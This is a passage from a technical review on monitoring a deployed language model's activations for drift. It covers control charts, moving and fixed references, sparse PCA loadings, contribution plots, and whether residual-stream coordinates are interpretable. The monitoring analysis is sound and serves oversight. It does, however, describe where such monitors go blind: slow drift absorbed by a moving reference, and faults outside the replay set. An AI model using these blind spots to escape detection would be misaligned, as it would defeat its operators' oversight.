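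Depending on the classifier, 2.0% to 9.5% of unshifted control streams of 500 scores had a false alarm. Each limit depended on the few most extreme of only 50 calibration streams, so chance may explain part of the spread. Some prompts appeared in both the calibration and control streams, so these rates may be too low.

One classifier's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on a more varied mixture of harmless prompts, including code, creative writing and longer conversations. Resetting the limits on a sample of that mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%, so a better fixed reference was enough. It might also have been enough for Malinovskaya and colleagues, whose reference images were unusually easy to classify.

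Leong also used principal components, but to repair the classifiers' output after a shift. For each prompt, a system gives a set of labels that should include the correct one 90% of the time. When jailbreak prompts replaced the ordinary ones, the sets included the correct label much less often. The repair gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new prompts, so it needs a second classifier to tell old from new. With a few hundred examples and embeddings of thousands of numbers, a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups, even two halves of the same sample. The second classifier found no old examples that resembled the new prompts, so the repair did almost nothing.

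Reducing the embeddings to 32 principal components raised the share of correct label sets from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard, and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 components, the repair failed again for both. Leong tested only one type of shift and didn't measure how often the set contained both labels, which would always be correct. The result is a good reason to use few components when comparing old traffic with new, but it isn't evidence that component charts detect drift, because the components played no part in raising the alarm.

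Leong recommends a moving reference for long deployments in which harmless traffic drifts, but the main tests used a fixed one. The study therefore does not show whether a moving reference would have missed real changes.

### Updating only when nothing seems wrong

A compromise is to update the reference but stop when there are signs of trouble. *Cautious learning* (Zago and Capizzi, 2023) describes such a scheme, which switches between fixed and updated estimates. *Guaranteed in-control control chart performance with cautious parameter learning* (Capizzi and Masarotto, 2020) describes a scheme that delays the updates instead, and reports much better detection than with widened limits. Both methods mainly address reference samples that are too small for precise estimates. A busy language model service has plenty of data, so it would gain less. A drift of 0.005 per observation would also give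 few signs of trouble, so the updates would continue.

In *An improved weighted recursive PCA algorithm for adaptive fault detection*, Portnoy, Melendez and colleagues (2016) update the components when false alarms become more frequent, provided engineers know there is no fault. The engineers have to learn this from something other than the chart. For a language model, replaying stored prompts can at least show whether the model has changed.

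### Separate models for separate kinds of traffic

Factories have a similar problem when they switch between normal operating modes, for example by burning a different type of coal. The usual solution is to give each mode its own model, with its own mean, components and limits. This requires data from every mode. *Self-learning sparse PCA for multimode process monitoring* (Zhang, Zhou and Chen, 2021) instead describes a method that keeps one sparse model and updates it when a new mode begins, without storing the old data.

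They add a penalty to the sparse component problem for changing loadings that were important in earlier modes:

γ Σ_j ω_j(*p*_j − *p*_j,old)²

Here *p*_j is the new loading of variable *j*, *p*_j,old is its previous loading, and γ sets how strongly the method protects old knowledge. The importance ω_j depends on how much changing that loading reduced the error during earlier training. The T-squared chart also blends the old and new covariances of the scores.

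The simulation had eight variables and two modes. The table shows how each method performed on mode 1 in two of the tests, one with a sudden fault and one with a slow drift.

| Method | False alarms, sudden fault test | False alarms, slow drift test | Drift detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model of mode 1 | 7.4% | 0% | 96.8% |
| Sparse model retrained on mode 2 | 93.4% | 65.2% | 98.8% |
| Self-learning sparse model | 2.4% | 4.6% | 90.6% |
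| Mixture with a model for each mode | 2.2% | 1.4% | 95.2% |
| Recursive PCA, updated continuously | 98.4% | 98.4% | 100% |

The self-learning model retained most of what the retrained model lost. The mixture of separate models did slightly better, but it needed data from both modes. On data from a power station's coal mill, with nine variables and three modes, the self-learning model did better than the mixture overall. For one fault, its false alarm rate was at most 1.5% in any mode, while the mixture's reached 41%. For another, the false alarm rate in the worst mode was 14% for the self-learning model and 51% for the mixture.

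Zhang and colleagues assume that the modes resemble one another, that switches are quick and that engineers know when they occur. A language model service runs all its modes at once, but this makes switching easier to handle because engineers can label each conversation by product, customer or language. They can then keep one reference for each type of traffic and separately chart each type's share of the total.

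Suppose programming conversations have an average score of 2 and all others an average of 0, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. At weekends, programming falls from 30% to 15% of the 10,000 conversations an hour. The overall average drops from 0.6 to 0.3, about 22 standard errors, although the scores within each group have not changed. If a fault then raises the score of every programming conversation by 0.1, the overall average rises by 0.015, or 1.2 standard errors. On a separate chart of the 1,500 programming conversations, the same fault moves the average by 3.9 standard errors.

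*Context-Aware Drift Detection* (2022) states the general aim that a detector should react only to changes that the mix of contexts doesn't explain. The choice of context labels is therefore important. If engineers sorted conversations by the model's own judgement of their topic, a change in the model could also change the sorting and be mistaken for a change in traffic. Labels from outside the model, such as the product name, avoid this.

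Using a separate chart for each type of traffic has drawbacks. False alarms add up across the charts, so each chart needs a wider limit. Collecting a decent reference for rare types takes a long time. A new type has no reference, but an alarm about it would be correct because the traffic has changed.

### Updated loadings name different coordinates

Updating a sparse model creates a further problem, because small changes in the data can change which coordinates have nonzero loadings in a component. Suppose a component has loadings of 0.55, 0.53, 0.47 and 0.44 on four coordinates before the L1 penalty, which here moves each loading towards zero by up to 0.5. Only the first two loadings stay nonzero. If slightly different traffic a month later swaps the second and third values, the nonzero loadings are on the first and third coordinates instead.

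| | January | February |
|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | (0.55, 0.53, 0.47, 0.44) | (0.55, 0.47, 0.53, 0.44) |
| After the penalty and rescaling | (0.86, 0.51, 0, 0) | (0.86, 0, 0.51, 0) |

The dense loadings differ by only about five degrees. Suppose the same fault raises all four coordinates by 3 in both months. The sparse score rises by 4.1 each time, but the January alarm lists coordinates 1 and 2, and the February alarm lists 1 and 3. An engineer comparing the two reports could easily conclude that the fault had moved.

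Zhang and colleagues' penalty only partly prevents this. They calculate a loading's importance from its changes during training, so a loading that stays at zero throughout has zero importance. When the next mode arrives, the penalty discourages important old coordinates from leaving the support but does nothing to stop new ones from joining, so the supports could grow with each update. Zhang and colleagues credit sparsity with making the model easy to interpret, but they report no loadings, so readers can't check whether the supports stayed the same.

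Recursive updates designed for ordinary components are worse because they can remove the zeros from sparse loadings. The version in *Monitoring nonstationary processes based on recursive cointegration analysis and elastic weight consolidation* (2021) multiplies the old loading matrix by another matrix, so each new component is a mixture of the old ones. For example, adding one tenth of a component with loadings (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71) to one with loadings (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) makes all four loadings non-zero.

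The simplest safeguard is to freeze the loadings and update only the means, the covariance of the scores and the control limits. Alarms from different months then refer to the same coordinates. Over time, the frozen components will describe traffic less well and Q will rise, so engineers will occasionally need to refit them. At each refit, they could run the old and new components side by side for a few weeks and report each alarm under both the old and new supports.

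### A moving chart for traffic, a fixed chart for the model

Another way to ease the dilemma is to use different references for the traffic and the model. Engineers would chart live traffic against a slowly moving reference, perhaps covering several months of traffic, and replayed prompts against a fixed one. No published study appears to have tested this combination.

The argument for keeping the replay reference fixed is strong. Helm and colleagues also used a fixed list of questions, but their agents drifted because they stored new answers in memory. A model with frozen weights has no such memory, so its activations on stored tokens should not drift. If the model changed in many tiny steps, comparing it with the fixed reference would measure their combined effect. Engineers would deliberately record a new reference after a planned release.

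Replay is harder to keep fixed when the system looks up documents or uses tools, which Xie lists among the sources of drift in deployed systems. If the system fetches new documents during a replay, the activations will change even if the model hasn't. Engineers can store the original documents with the prompts, but then only the traffic chart can detect a fault in the retrieval system.

The moving traffic chart would still miss slow changes, such as a type of misuse that grows over a year. Engineers could partly compensate by comparing the current reference with the original one every three months. In the earlier example, two windows of 200 independent observations taken 2,000 observations apart would differ by 10, with a standard error of 0.1. Most such differences would be harmless, so someone would have to read sample conversations to find out what had changed. Four reviews a year are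 manageable, whereas people soon ignore a fixed chart that gives alarms every hour.

The combination also can't detect a change in the model that affects only prompts missing from the replay set, if the change is slow enough for the traffic reference to absorb it. Helm and colleagues' conjecture would predict this gap. A moving chart alone leaves a much larger one, because it can also miss gradual changes that affect the replayed prompts.

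### A trial on six months of traffic

Engineers could first measure how much of the drift comes from changes in the traffic mix. They could take six months of activations from a service with a complete release log and calculate how much of the variation in each score's hourly average is explained by the shares of the different traffic types. If the shares explain nearly all of it, a fixed reference for each type should be enough. If they explain little, the traffic within each type is drifting too.

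The engineers could then run four charts on the same data, with limits tuned on the first month: a fixed chart, a moving chart, fixed charts for each type of traffic, and the combination with replay. They could measure how often harmless traffic triggers each chart by counting alarms in periods when no release was logged and the replayed activations were unchanged.

To measure what the charts miss, engineers would need copies of the model with small known changes to the weights. They could introduce each change suddenly in one run and gradually in another, sending a growing share of both live and replayed prompts to the altered copy over several window lengths. They should also refit the sparse components every month and apply the same artificial shift to the same 20 coordinates each time. If the coordinates identified for that shift mostly differ between the January and June components,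 engineers should freeze the loadings, even if updated loadings detect drift slightly sooner.

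## Do sparse loadings identify the coordinates that moved?

A sparse component narrows an alarm to a short list of coordinates, but the list may omit those that moved, and the charts may not show which of the listed coordinates moved. The arithmetic and the industrial trials suggest that sparse components help most when several coordinates in the same component's support move together. When one coordinate moves alone, ordinary components usually identify it at least as well.

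### How one shift spreads

The standard tool for attribution is the contribution plot, which divides the charted number among the coordinates so that engineers can inspect the largest shares first. A coordinate's contribution to Q is its squared residual. The residuals come from multiplying the observation by the residual projection matrix **C**:

**e** = **Cx**, with **C** = **I** − **P**(**P**ᵀ**P**)⁻¹**P**ᵀ

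For ordinary components, **P**ᵀ**P** is the identity matrix and drops out. Suppose coordinate *j* shifts by *f* while all the others stay at their means. Then **x** contains *f* in position *j* and zeros elsewhere, so the residual of coordinate *i* is

*e*_i = *c*_ij *f*

where *c*_ij is entry (*i*, *j*) of **C**. With ordinary components, this entry for two different coordinates is −Σ_l *p*_il *p*_jl, which adds up the products of their loadings across the components. A shift in one coordinate therefore usually leaves a residual in every coordinate that shares a component with it. This is smearing. It happens because the model rebuilds all the coordinates from the scores, which the shifted coordinate has changed. Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues (2013), in *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control*, point out that smearing tends to be strongest between variables that normally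 move together, since their loadings are similar.

In the four-coordinate example, a shift of 2 in the first coordinate gives contributions of 2.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25 with the dense component, so an engineer would inspect the right coordinate first. With the two sparse components, (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71), the residuals are (1, −1, 0, 0) and the contributions are 1, 1, 0 and 0. These contributions correctly rule out the third and fourth coordinates but don't show which of the first two moved. The first sparse component fits those two coordinates with equal values, so raising the first by 2 leaves the same residuals as lowering the second by 2.

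The zeros come from the subspace, because **C**, like T-squared and Q, depends only on the subspace. The two dense components that span the same plane would also give 1, 1, 0 and 0.

Alcala and Qin (2008), in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring*, proposed a different measure. They correct one coordinate by whatever amount lowers the charted number most, and use the reduction as that coordinate's contribution. For a charted number of the form **x**ᵀ**Mx**, the reduction is

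RBC_i = (**Mx**)_i² / *m*_ii

For Q, **M** is **C**, so the formula divides each squared residual by *c*_ii. Alcala and Qin proved that when one coordinate shifts and the rest stay at their means, no other coordinate has a larger reconstruction-based contribution. This guarantee doesn't hold for ordinary contributions. If a model of three variables drops one component whose loadings are (0.8, 0.5, 0.33), a fault in the third variable always gives the first variable 64% of Q.

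However, the guarantee allows ties. In that three-variable case, all three reconstruction-based contributions are equal, and in the sparse example, the first two coordinates get 2 each. The combined index, which adds Q and T-squared after dividing each by its limit, breaks the second tie. Its reconstruction-based contributions are 2.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, because T-squared takes account of the second pair, which agrees with the second coordinate but not the first.

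Alcala and Qin also simulated 2,000 faults, each in a single variable of a six-variable process. Among the faults that Q detected, the faulty variable had the largest ordinary contribution to Q in 78.3% of cases. It had the largest reconstruction-based contribution in 90.9% of cases for Q and 97.9% for the combined index.

### Contributions or plain deviations?

A simpler method is to rank the variables by each one's distance from its mean after the alarm sounds, without using the components. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues compared this with contribution plots on another simulated process with six variables, using 3,000 faulty samples for each size of fault. Reconstruction-based contributions to Q did better than plain ranking for small faults in one variable, and both were always right for large ones. When two variables were faulty, plain ranking did better overall, and ordinary contributions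 to Q were correct in at most 7% of samples.

They recommend plain ranking unless the components have a clear physical interpretation, in which case engineers should look at which score moved and treat its variables as a group. Sparse loadings are an attempt to give the components such an interpretation.

Fuentes-García, Maciá-Fernández and Camacho (2017), in *Evaluation of Diagnosis Methods in PCA-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control*, also found plain ranking more reliable on simulated and realistic data. They altered chosen variables in normal observations until T-squared or Q reached a set multiple of its limit, then divided the average contribution of the altered variables by that of the others. This test favours plain ranking because an altered value stays on its original side of the mean and usually ends up far from it.

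A fault can also move a coordinate towards its mean. The table shows the same shift of 2 in the first coordinate from two starting points. In the second column, all four coordinates were at −2 before the shift, which is normal for coordinates that rise and fall together.

| Method | Observation (2, 0, 0, 0) | Observation (0, −2, −2, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ranking, squared values | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 4, 4, 4 |
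| Squared residuals, dense component | 2.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Squared residuals, sparse components | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Residual times value, dense component | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Combined index, reconstruction-based, sparse components | 2.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 2.0, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 |

In the second case, plain ranking wrongly identifies the three coordinates that did not move as having moved. Ranking by the product of residual and value, another common type of contribution, makes the same mistake, although it did best of the three types when Van den Kerkhof and colleagues tested faults in two variables.

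For lasting drift, engineers can avoid this problem by averaging over many conversations. The starting values then average out to the reference mean, so the average resembles the first column and plain ranking works. A shift of half a standard deviation, averaged over 100 independent conversations, is five standard errors. Among 4,095 unshifted coordinates, fewer than one on average would be more than four standard errors from its mean by chance. Contributions are therefore most useful for short events, when there are few conversations to average.

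Engineers can also accumulate the rankings over time. Cartocci, Costante and colleagues (2022) did this for 18 sensors on a light aircraft in *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis*. Every tenth of a second, the sensor with the largest contribution gained 0.01 points and every other sensor lost 0.005, down to a minimum of zero. A sensor counted as faulty once it reached 0.2 points, which takes at least two seconds. A sensor's points tend to rise only if it ranks first more than a third of the time, so the effect of brief ranking errors fades. The team added constant errors of up to 3 metres per second to real airspeed readings and found the method very effective, particularly against false alarms. They assumed that a perfect detector had already noticed the fault.

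### Supports of 20 in a vector of 4,096

The tie in the sparse example occurs only because the support has two coordinates. For one component with *s* equal loadings, a shift of *f* in one coordinate of the support leaves a residual of (1 − 1/*s*)*f* in that coordinate and −*f*/*s* in each of the others.

| Non-zero loadings | Residual in shifted coordinate | Residual in each of the others | Ratio of contributions |
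|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5*f* | −0.5*f* | 1 |
| 4 | 0.75*f* | −0.25*f* | 9 |
| 20 | 0.95*f* | −0.05*f* | 361 |
| 4,096 | 0.9998*f* | −0.0002*f* | 17 million |

Smearing in Q nearly disappears as a component's support grows, so a dense component attributes a shift in one coordinate even better than a sparse one. Keeping 20 dense components hardly changes this, because the shifted coordinate loses a share of its residual equal to the sum of its squared loadings, which averages 20/4,096, or 0.5%. Ordinary noise is a greater problem than smearing, since about eleven of 4,096 normal coordinates exceed three standard deviations on any one observation. A shift of that size wouldn't stand out with either kind of component.

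T-squared behaves very differently. If the model has one component with score *t* and variance λ, the standard formula gives coordinate *i* a contribution of

*p*_i² *t*²/λ

These contributions have the same proportions whichever coordinate moved. The reconstruction-based ones all equal *t*²/λ, because correcting any coordinate with a non-zero loading can bring the score back to zero. An alarm on a dense component therefore leaves all 4,096 coordinates as candidates, compared with 20 for a sparse one. Bersimis and colleagues note that T-squared can be split into independent parts for the variables in more than one way, so with several components the contributions also depend on which split is used.

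Sparse components have the clearest advantage when all the coordinates in a component's support shift. Suppose a component has 20 coordinates with equal loadings and correlations of 0.2 with one another, and a fault raises each by two standard deviations. The component's score then rises by 4.1 of its own standard deviations, so it exceeds a limit of 3.29 on nearly four in five observations. Ranking the coordinates of a single observation by their distance from the mean would not identify these 20, because about 185 of the other 4,076 would be at least two standard deviations from their means by chance. A Q chart with few components would probably miss the fault, because the fault adds only about 80 to the Q statistic, whose standard deviation is at least 90 even when the coordinates are independent.

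This advantage requires the fault to match both the support and the signs of the loadings. If ten of the coordinates rose and ten fell by the same amount, the score would not change.

### When the support is wrong

Overlapping supports let a fault spread beyond the component that contains it. With the earlier loadings (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0, 0.71, 0.71) and corrected scores and residuals, a shift of *f* in the third variable gives residuals of *f*/3, −*f*/3 and *f*/3. The first variable therefore looks as suspicious as the third, although the two share no component. The term (**P**ᵀ**P**)⁻¹ carries the shift to the first variable through the middle one. The effect is weaker with larger supports. If two components have 20 equal loadings each and share 15 coordinates, a shift in a coordinate that belongs only to the first component also affects the five that belong only to the second, but each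 of their contributions is less than 1% of the shifted coordinate's.

*Sparse Principal Component Analysis via Rotation and Truncation* (2014) observes that very sparse orthogonal loadings usually have disjoint supports, which avoids this problem. But according to *Sparse PCA With Multiple Components* (2022), keeping the loadings orthogonal is usually difficult with methods that compute one component at a time.

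Methods that find sparse components one at a time can also group coordinates badly. *Sparse PCA via Bipartite Matchings* (2015) gives an example with four variables and two components of two loadings each. The best first pair is variables 1 and 4, which leaves 2 and 3 for the second component. Choosing both pairs together groups 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and captures more variance. *Combinatorial Sparse PCA Beyond the Spiked Identity Model* (2026) gives a more extreme example, where the two leading patterns involve only two coordinates. If the first component removed is almost exactly right but has three non-zero loadings, every loading in the next component is non-zero.

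Highly correlated coordinates cause a different error, and the main risk is that the list of moved coordinates will be incomplete. If two coordinates have a correlation of 0.99, a sparse method loses little variance by keeping only one. When a fault moves both, an alarm on the score points only to the one that was kept. When only the omitted coordinate moves, the change appears in Q without smearing onto other coordinates.

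Outliers can produce a support that is stable but useless, such as the earlier component whose only loading is on a coordinate that spikes on first tokens. The PCA model reproduces that coordinate exactly, so shifts in it cannot affect Q, and its variance is so large that ordinary shifts barely change T-squared.

Unequal autocorrelation, which cut the first component's share of the variance from 95% to 54% in the earlier simulation, can split a group. Combining two standardised coordinates equally gives a component with a variance of 1 + *r*, where *r* is their correlation, compared with 1 for either alone. The second coordinate therefore adds *r*, which easily justifies a non-zero loading at 0.9, but at 0.09 the penalty may remove it. Charting conversation averages should largely fix this. If the same events drive both coordinates, differences in how quickly the effects fade matter less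 in a long average, and in that simulation the correlation would return to nearly 0.9.

### How often methods choose the wrong coordinates

*A Guide for Sparse PCA* (Guerra-Urzola, Van Deun and colleagues, 2021) tested six methods on simulated data with up to 1,000 variables and 100 or 500 observations. It gave every method the true number of components and the true proportion of zeros. Its misidentification rate is the share of true zeros that a method estimated as non-zero.

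When the loadings are very sparse, the share of true zero loadings that a method wrongly makes non-zero is low even if the method puts every non-zero loading in the wrong place. If 80% of the true loadings are zero and the method makes 20% of the loadings non-zero, all in the wrong places, this rate is 20/80, or 25%. For one component with 20 non-zero loadings out of 4,096, the worst possible rate is about 0.5%. Counting how many of the 20 named coordinates are right gives engineers a better measure.

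The pathSPCA method came close to the worst possible rate. When both weights and loadings were sparse, Zou's method did much worse with 100 or 1,000 variables than with ten, yet it still explained around 80% of the variance. The best method for recovering zeros, by Shen and Huang, finds components one at a time. Camacho Páez and colleagues preferred Zou's method partly because it avoids the artefacts of that approach. Guerra-Urzola and colleagues did not measure artefacts, so the two recommendations don't directly conflict.

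They also analysed 500 people's answers to a personality questionnaire with 48 items for each of five traits. Shen and Huang's method gave each component 64 non-zero loadings. One component had 43 of them on conscientiousness items and another had 41 on openness items, but the others were more mixed. A method called GPower explained more variance, 22% against 18%, but almost entirely left out neuroticism. If the questionnaire were a process monitored with GPower's components, most changes in the neuroticism answers would affect only Q.

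The simulated data were normal and independent, and activations fit neither assumption as well. Engineers also never know the true number of zeros, though a busy service can supply far more than 500 conversations. Engineers can check the stability of their supports by randomly splitting the reference conversations in half many times and fitting the components to each half. Two random supports of 20 coordinates out of 4,096 share about 0.1 coordinates on average, so an overlap of 15 would show that the method had found a repeatable pattern. An unstable support gives poor attribution, though stability doesn't prove that a support is useful, as the outlier example shows.

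### Looking for a sparse shift instead

The case for sparse components assumes that a fault will follow patterns in the reference data. A rival approach assumes only that the fault affects few coordinates. It uses ordinary components for the charts and, after an alarm, looks for the sparsest shift **f** that would explain the observation:

minimise (**x** − **f**)ᵀ**M**(**x** − **f**) + λ‖**f**‖₁

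The first term is what the charted number would be after removing the shift, and the L1 penalty, with strength λ, sets small entries of **f** to zero. In the four-coordinate example with the dense component, setting λ = 0.6 and **M** = **C** gives the solution (1.6, 0, 0, 0). This correctly identifies only the first coordinate as shifted, but underestimates the shift of 2. With the two sparse components, the same calculation can't distinguish between the first two coordinates, because Q contains no information about which one moved. Using the matrix of the combined index solves this.

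Variable-selection charts apply the same idea to detection by finding the few coordinates whose shift best explains the latest observation or running average, then charting how much T-squared falls when that shift is corrected. With all four components kept, the observation (2, 0, 0, 0) has a T-squared of 30.3. Correcting the first coordinate removes all of it, whereas correcting any other removes only 3.1. Because the chart reports the best match of many, it needs a wider limit than a test of one coordinate chosen in advance. *Large Multistream Data Analytics for Monitoring and Diagnostics in Manufacturing Systems* (2018) reviews a diagnostic method based on the adaptive lasso, which penalises coordinates less if their initial estimates are large.

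Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2020) explain in *Structured Sparsity Modeling for Improved Multivariate Statistical Analysis based Fault Isolation* that the L1 penalty also has trouble with strongly correlated variables, because a healthy variable that closely follows a faulty one can receive part of the estimated shift. They add knowledge of how the variables are connected, for example by penalising whole groups (group lasso), groups and single variables together (sparse group lasso), or the branches of a tree.

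They tested these penalties on 15 simulated variables in four groups. The first fault lowered variable 7 by 1.5, and the second scaled down variables 2, 3 and 15.

| Method | Named for variable 7 fault | Named for variables 2, 3 and 15 fault |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, no penalty | 7, also 1, 2, 6, 10 | 2, 3, 15, also 1, 10, 11 |
| L1 penalty | 7, also 10 | 2, 3, 15, also 1, 11 |
| Group lasso | All five in its group | All eight in two groups |
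| Tree | 7 | 2, 3, 15 |

The sparse group lasso also located the second fault exactly. Specifying in advance that one wrongly flagged variable was healthy improved the method's results, but engineers will rarely know this about an unfamiliar fault.

In a test on 46 variables from a power station's coal mill, reconstruction without a penalty flagged many variables. The tree version flagged 12: seven outlet temperatures, two signals for an air valve and three oil temperatures. It flagged the outlet temperatures first and the others about 100 samples later, which matched the operators' finding that falling outlet temperatures had caused the control system to respond. These are good results, but Chen and colleagues judged them from plots and acknowledge that a quantitative score is needed.

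A language model has no plant diagram from which to draw a tree. Chen and colleagues suggest grouping variables by their correlations when the structure is unknown. The supports of sparse components could serve as those groups, and an engineer could then test whether a whole support had shifted or only some of its coordinates.

*Structured Pattern Discovery using Dictionary Learning for Incipient Fault Detection and Isolation* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) argues against testing variables one at a time, because a fault that involves several variables also changes how they interact. The method learns a few sparse fault patterns from a moving window of recent data, and sets a variable to zero in those patterns if it contributes little to the variance that the normal model leaves unexplained. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report better results than existing methods on one simulation and two industrial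 processes. The method is appealing for activations because it selects coordinates from the drift itself rather than from earlier traffic.

### An experiment with known shifts

No published study appears to have measured how accurately sparse components name shifted coordinates in a language model's activations. Engineers could do this by extending the trial proposed earlier for serially dependent data, which adds known shifts to normal conversations. They would prepare four versions of its reference and test sets:

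1. The recorded activations.
2. A shuffled version, in which whole activation vectors swap places at random between conversations.
3. A version with normalised tails, in which each coordinate's values keep their order of size but take the spacing of a normal distribution.
4. A version that is both shuffled and normalised.

Shuffling tokens between conversations doesn't change the covariance matrix of all the tokens, so components fitted to single tokens stay the same. But it changes the conversation averages. Differences in memory should matter less in those averages if the tokens stay in their original conversations. The engineers should therefore fit components to averages as well as to tokens, and scale each shift to the spread of the data in that version so that all the shifts are equally easy to detect.

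In separate runs, they would then shift one coordinate, 20 random coordinates, 20 strongly correlated ones and 200 random ones. They should choose these coordinates without looking at the fitted supports, since shifting a whole support would guarantee the sparse components a good result. As in the earlier trial, some runs should alter every token and others only five tokens per conversation.

For each alarm, the engineers would compare the lists of coordinates from sparse supports, contributions with ordinary components, an L1-penalised shift and plain ranking of average deviations. Precision is the share of named coordinates that moved, and recall is the share of moved coordinates that the method named. If 20 coordinates moved and a method names 30, of which 15 are right, its precision is 50% and its recall is 75%. Random guessing would have a precision of about 0.5%. A method that names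 20 coordinates can't exceed 10% recall when 200 moved, so low recall in that case would reflect the length of the list. The engineers should also report missed alarms, because a method could look accurate by giving alarms only for easy shifts.

Each of the four threats has its own comparison:

| Possible cause of wrong names | Comparison that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Overlapping supports | Overlapping against separate supports, with the same number of loadings |
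| Interchangeable coordinates | Exact matches against a score that also accepts near-duplicates |
| Outliers | Recorded tails against normalised tails |
| Unequal autocorrelation | Recorded against shuffled conversation averages |

If normalising the tails raises precision from 20% to 80%, for example, clipping is more worth pursuing than a new sparse method. If accepting near-duplicates accounts for most of the improvement, engineers should report groups of coordinates. If ranking coordinates by their averages works as well as sparse supports on lasting shifts, a monitor for slow drift can chart ordinary components and use ranked deviations to explain the drift.

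## Does a named coordinate explain the drift?

When a chart in a chemical plant points to sensor 17, the engineers can look up what sensor 17 measures. Language models come with no list of what each coordinate represents, so "coordinate 1,207" is only a position in a vector. Attributing drift therefore means identifying three things: the coordinate that moved, the concept it represents, and the cause of the change. Sparse components can help identify the coordinate, but identifying the concept depends on whether the charted coordinates are interpretable.

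### Any rotation gives the same model

The coordinates of the residual stream have no guaranteed meaning, because engineers can rotate the whole stream without changing the model's outputs. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a whole transformer. As in the quantisation methods described earlier, changes to the weights undo the rotation wherever a layer reads the stream. *ARO* (2026) points out that the layers, the embeddings and the output matrix must all share one rotation, because all the layers add to the same stream.

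The proof requires that the normalisation applied before each layer reads the stream commutes with the rotation. Plain RMSNorm commutes because it only divides the vector by a multiple of its length. LayerNorm doesn't, because it first subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. For a random rotation of 64 coordinates, *KroQuant* (2026) measured a largest discrepancy of 0.0000017 with RMSNorm and 0.92 with LayerNorm. Many models also multiply each normalised coordinate by its own learned scale, which breaks the symmetry. But Ashkboos and colleagues show how to move the mean subtraction and the scales into the neighbouring weight matrices, which leaves plain RMSNorm without changing the model's outputs, so the condition excludes few models.

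If a model's stream has two coordinates, (3, 4), dividing by its length gives (0.6, 0.8), and a neuron with weights (2, 1) computes 2.0. Rotating both the stream and the weights by 45 degrees gives a copy of the model with stream (−0.71, 4.95) and weights (0.71, 2.12), and the neuron still computes 2.0 after the division. If a fault raises the second coordinate of the original stream by 1, the same fault changes the copy's two coordinates by −0.71 and 0.71. The two models behave identically, but an alarm would list one coordinate for the original and two for the copy.

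### Training leaves some axes special

The outlier coordinates described earlier show that the axes are not arbitrary. If they were, nothing would distinguish one coordinate from another. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause of such outliers in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates produced values above 6, which they counted as outliers. They also calculated the kurtosis across the coordinates of each vector, which should be 3 if the axes are arbitrary. It was far higher, and fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation.

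Removing the axis-dependent parts of LayerNorm didn't get rid of the heavy tails. A model trained with a fixed rotation between the residual stream and the layers, so that the two used different axes, learned just as well. Its heavy tails were along the axes in which the layers stored their weights, not along the stream's own axes, so the special axes seem to be a side effect of training.

Elhage and colleagues provisionally blamed Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's own gradients. Plain gradient descent scales every weight's update by the same factor. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* describes the difference in terms of rotating the parameters, training the model and rotating them back. With gradient descent, this gives the same model as training without the rotation, but with Adam it gives a different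 one.

Later results support this explanation. In *From Attention to Activation*, small GPT-2 models had a kurtosis of 140 when trained with Adam and about 3 with gradient descent. The models trained with gradient descent also learned less well, but a version of Adam that works in rotated axes removed the outliers without reducing performance. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) also found fewer outliers with training algorithms that work in rotated axes. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained pairs of equivalent transformers that differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. Under Adam, the paired models diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their attention matrices differed by 56%. Singh did not test the residual stream.

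A residual-stream coordinate can stand out without representing anything meaningful in the input. *From Attention to Activation* suggests that this is true of the coordinates with outliers, because the same ones have outliers whatever the text. The model may still need these coordinates, as the experiments that set them to zero indicated. On a control chart, a named coordinate lets engineers compare a model with its own past, but it doesn't tell them what changed, and the same coordinate could represent something else in a retrained model.

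### Neurons have axes of their own

Neurons inside a layer are different because each applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the stream, and this function fixes the axes. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees first, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Because the results differ, the surrounding weights can't absorb a general rotation, which mixes the neurons' values, though they can absorb a reordering of the neurons.

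A chart of neurons therefore has coordinates that the computation distinguishes. But for years most researchers thought that neurons did not each have a single meaning. Anthropic (2023) called many neurons polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs, and cited a neuron in a vision model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists older evidence, including a small language model whose neurons fired on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. If that is right, a list of 20 neurons is hardly more informative than a list of 20 residual-stream coordinates.

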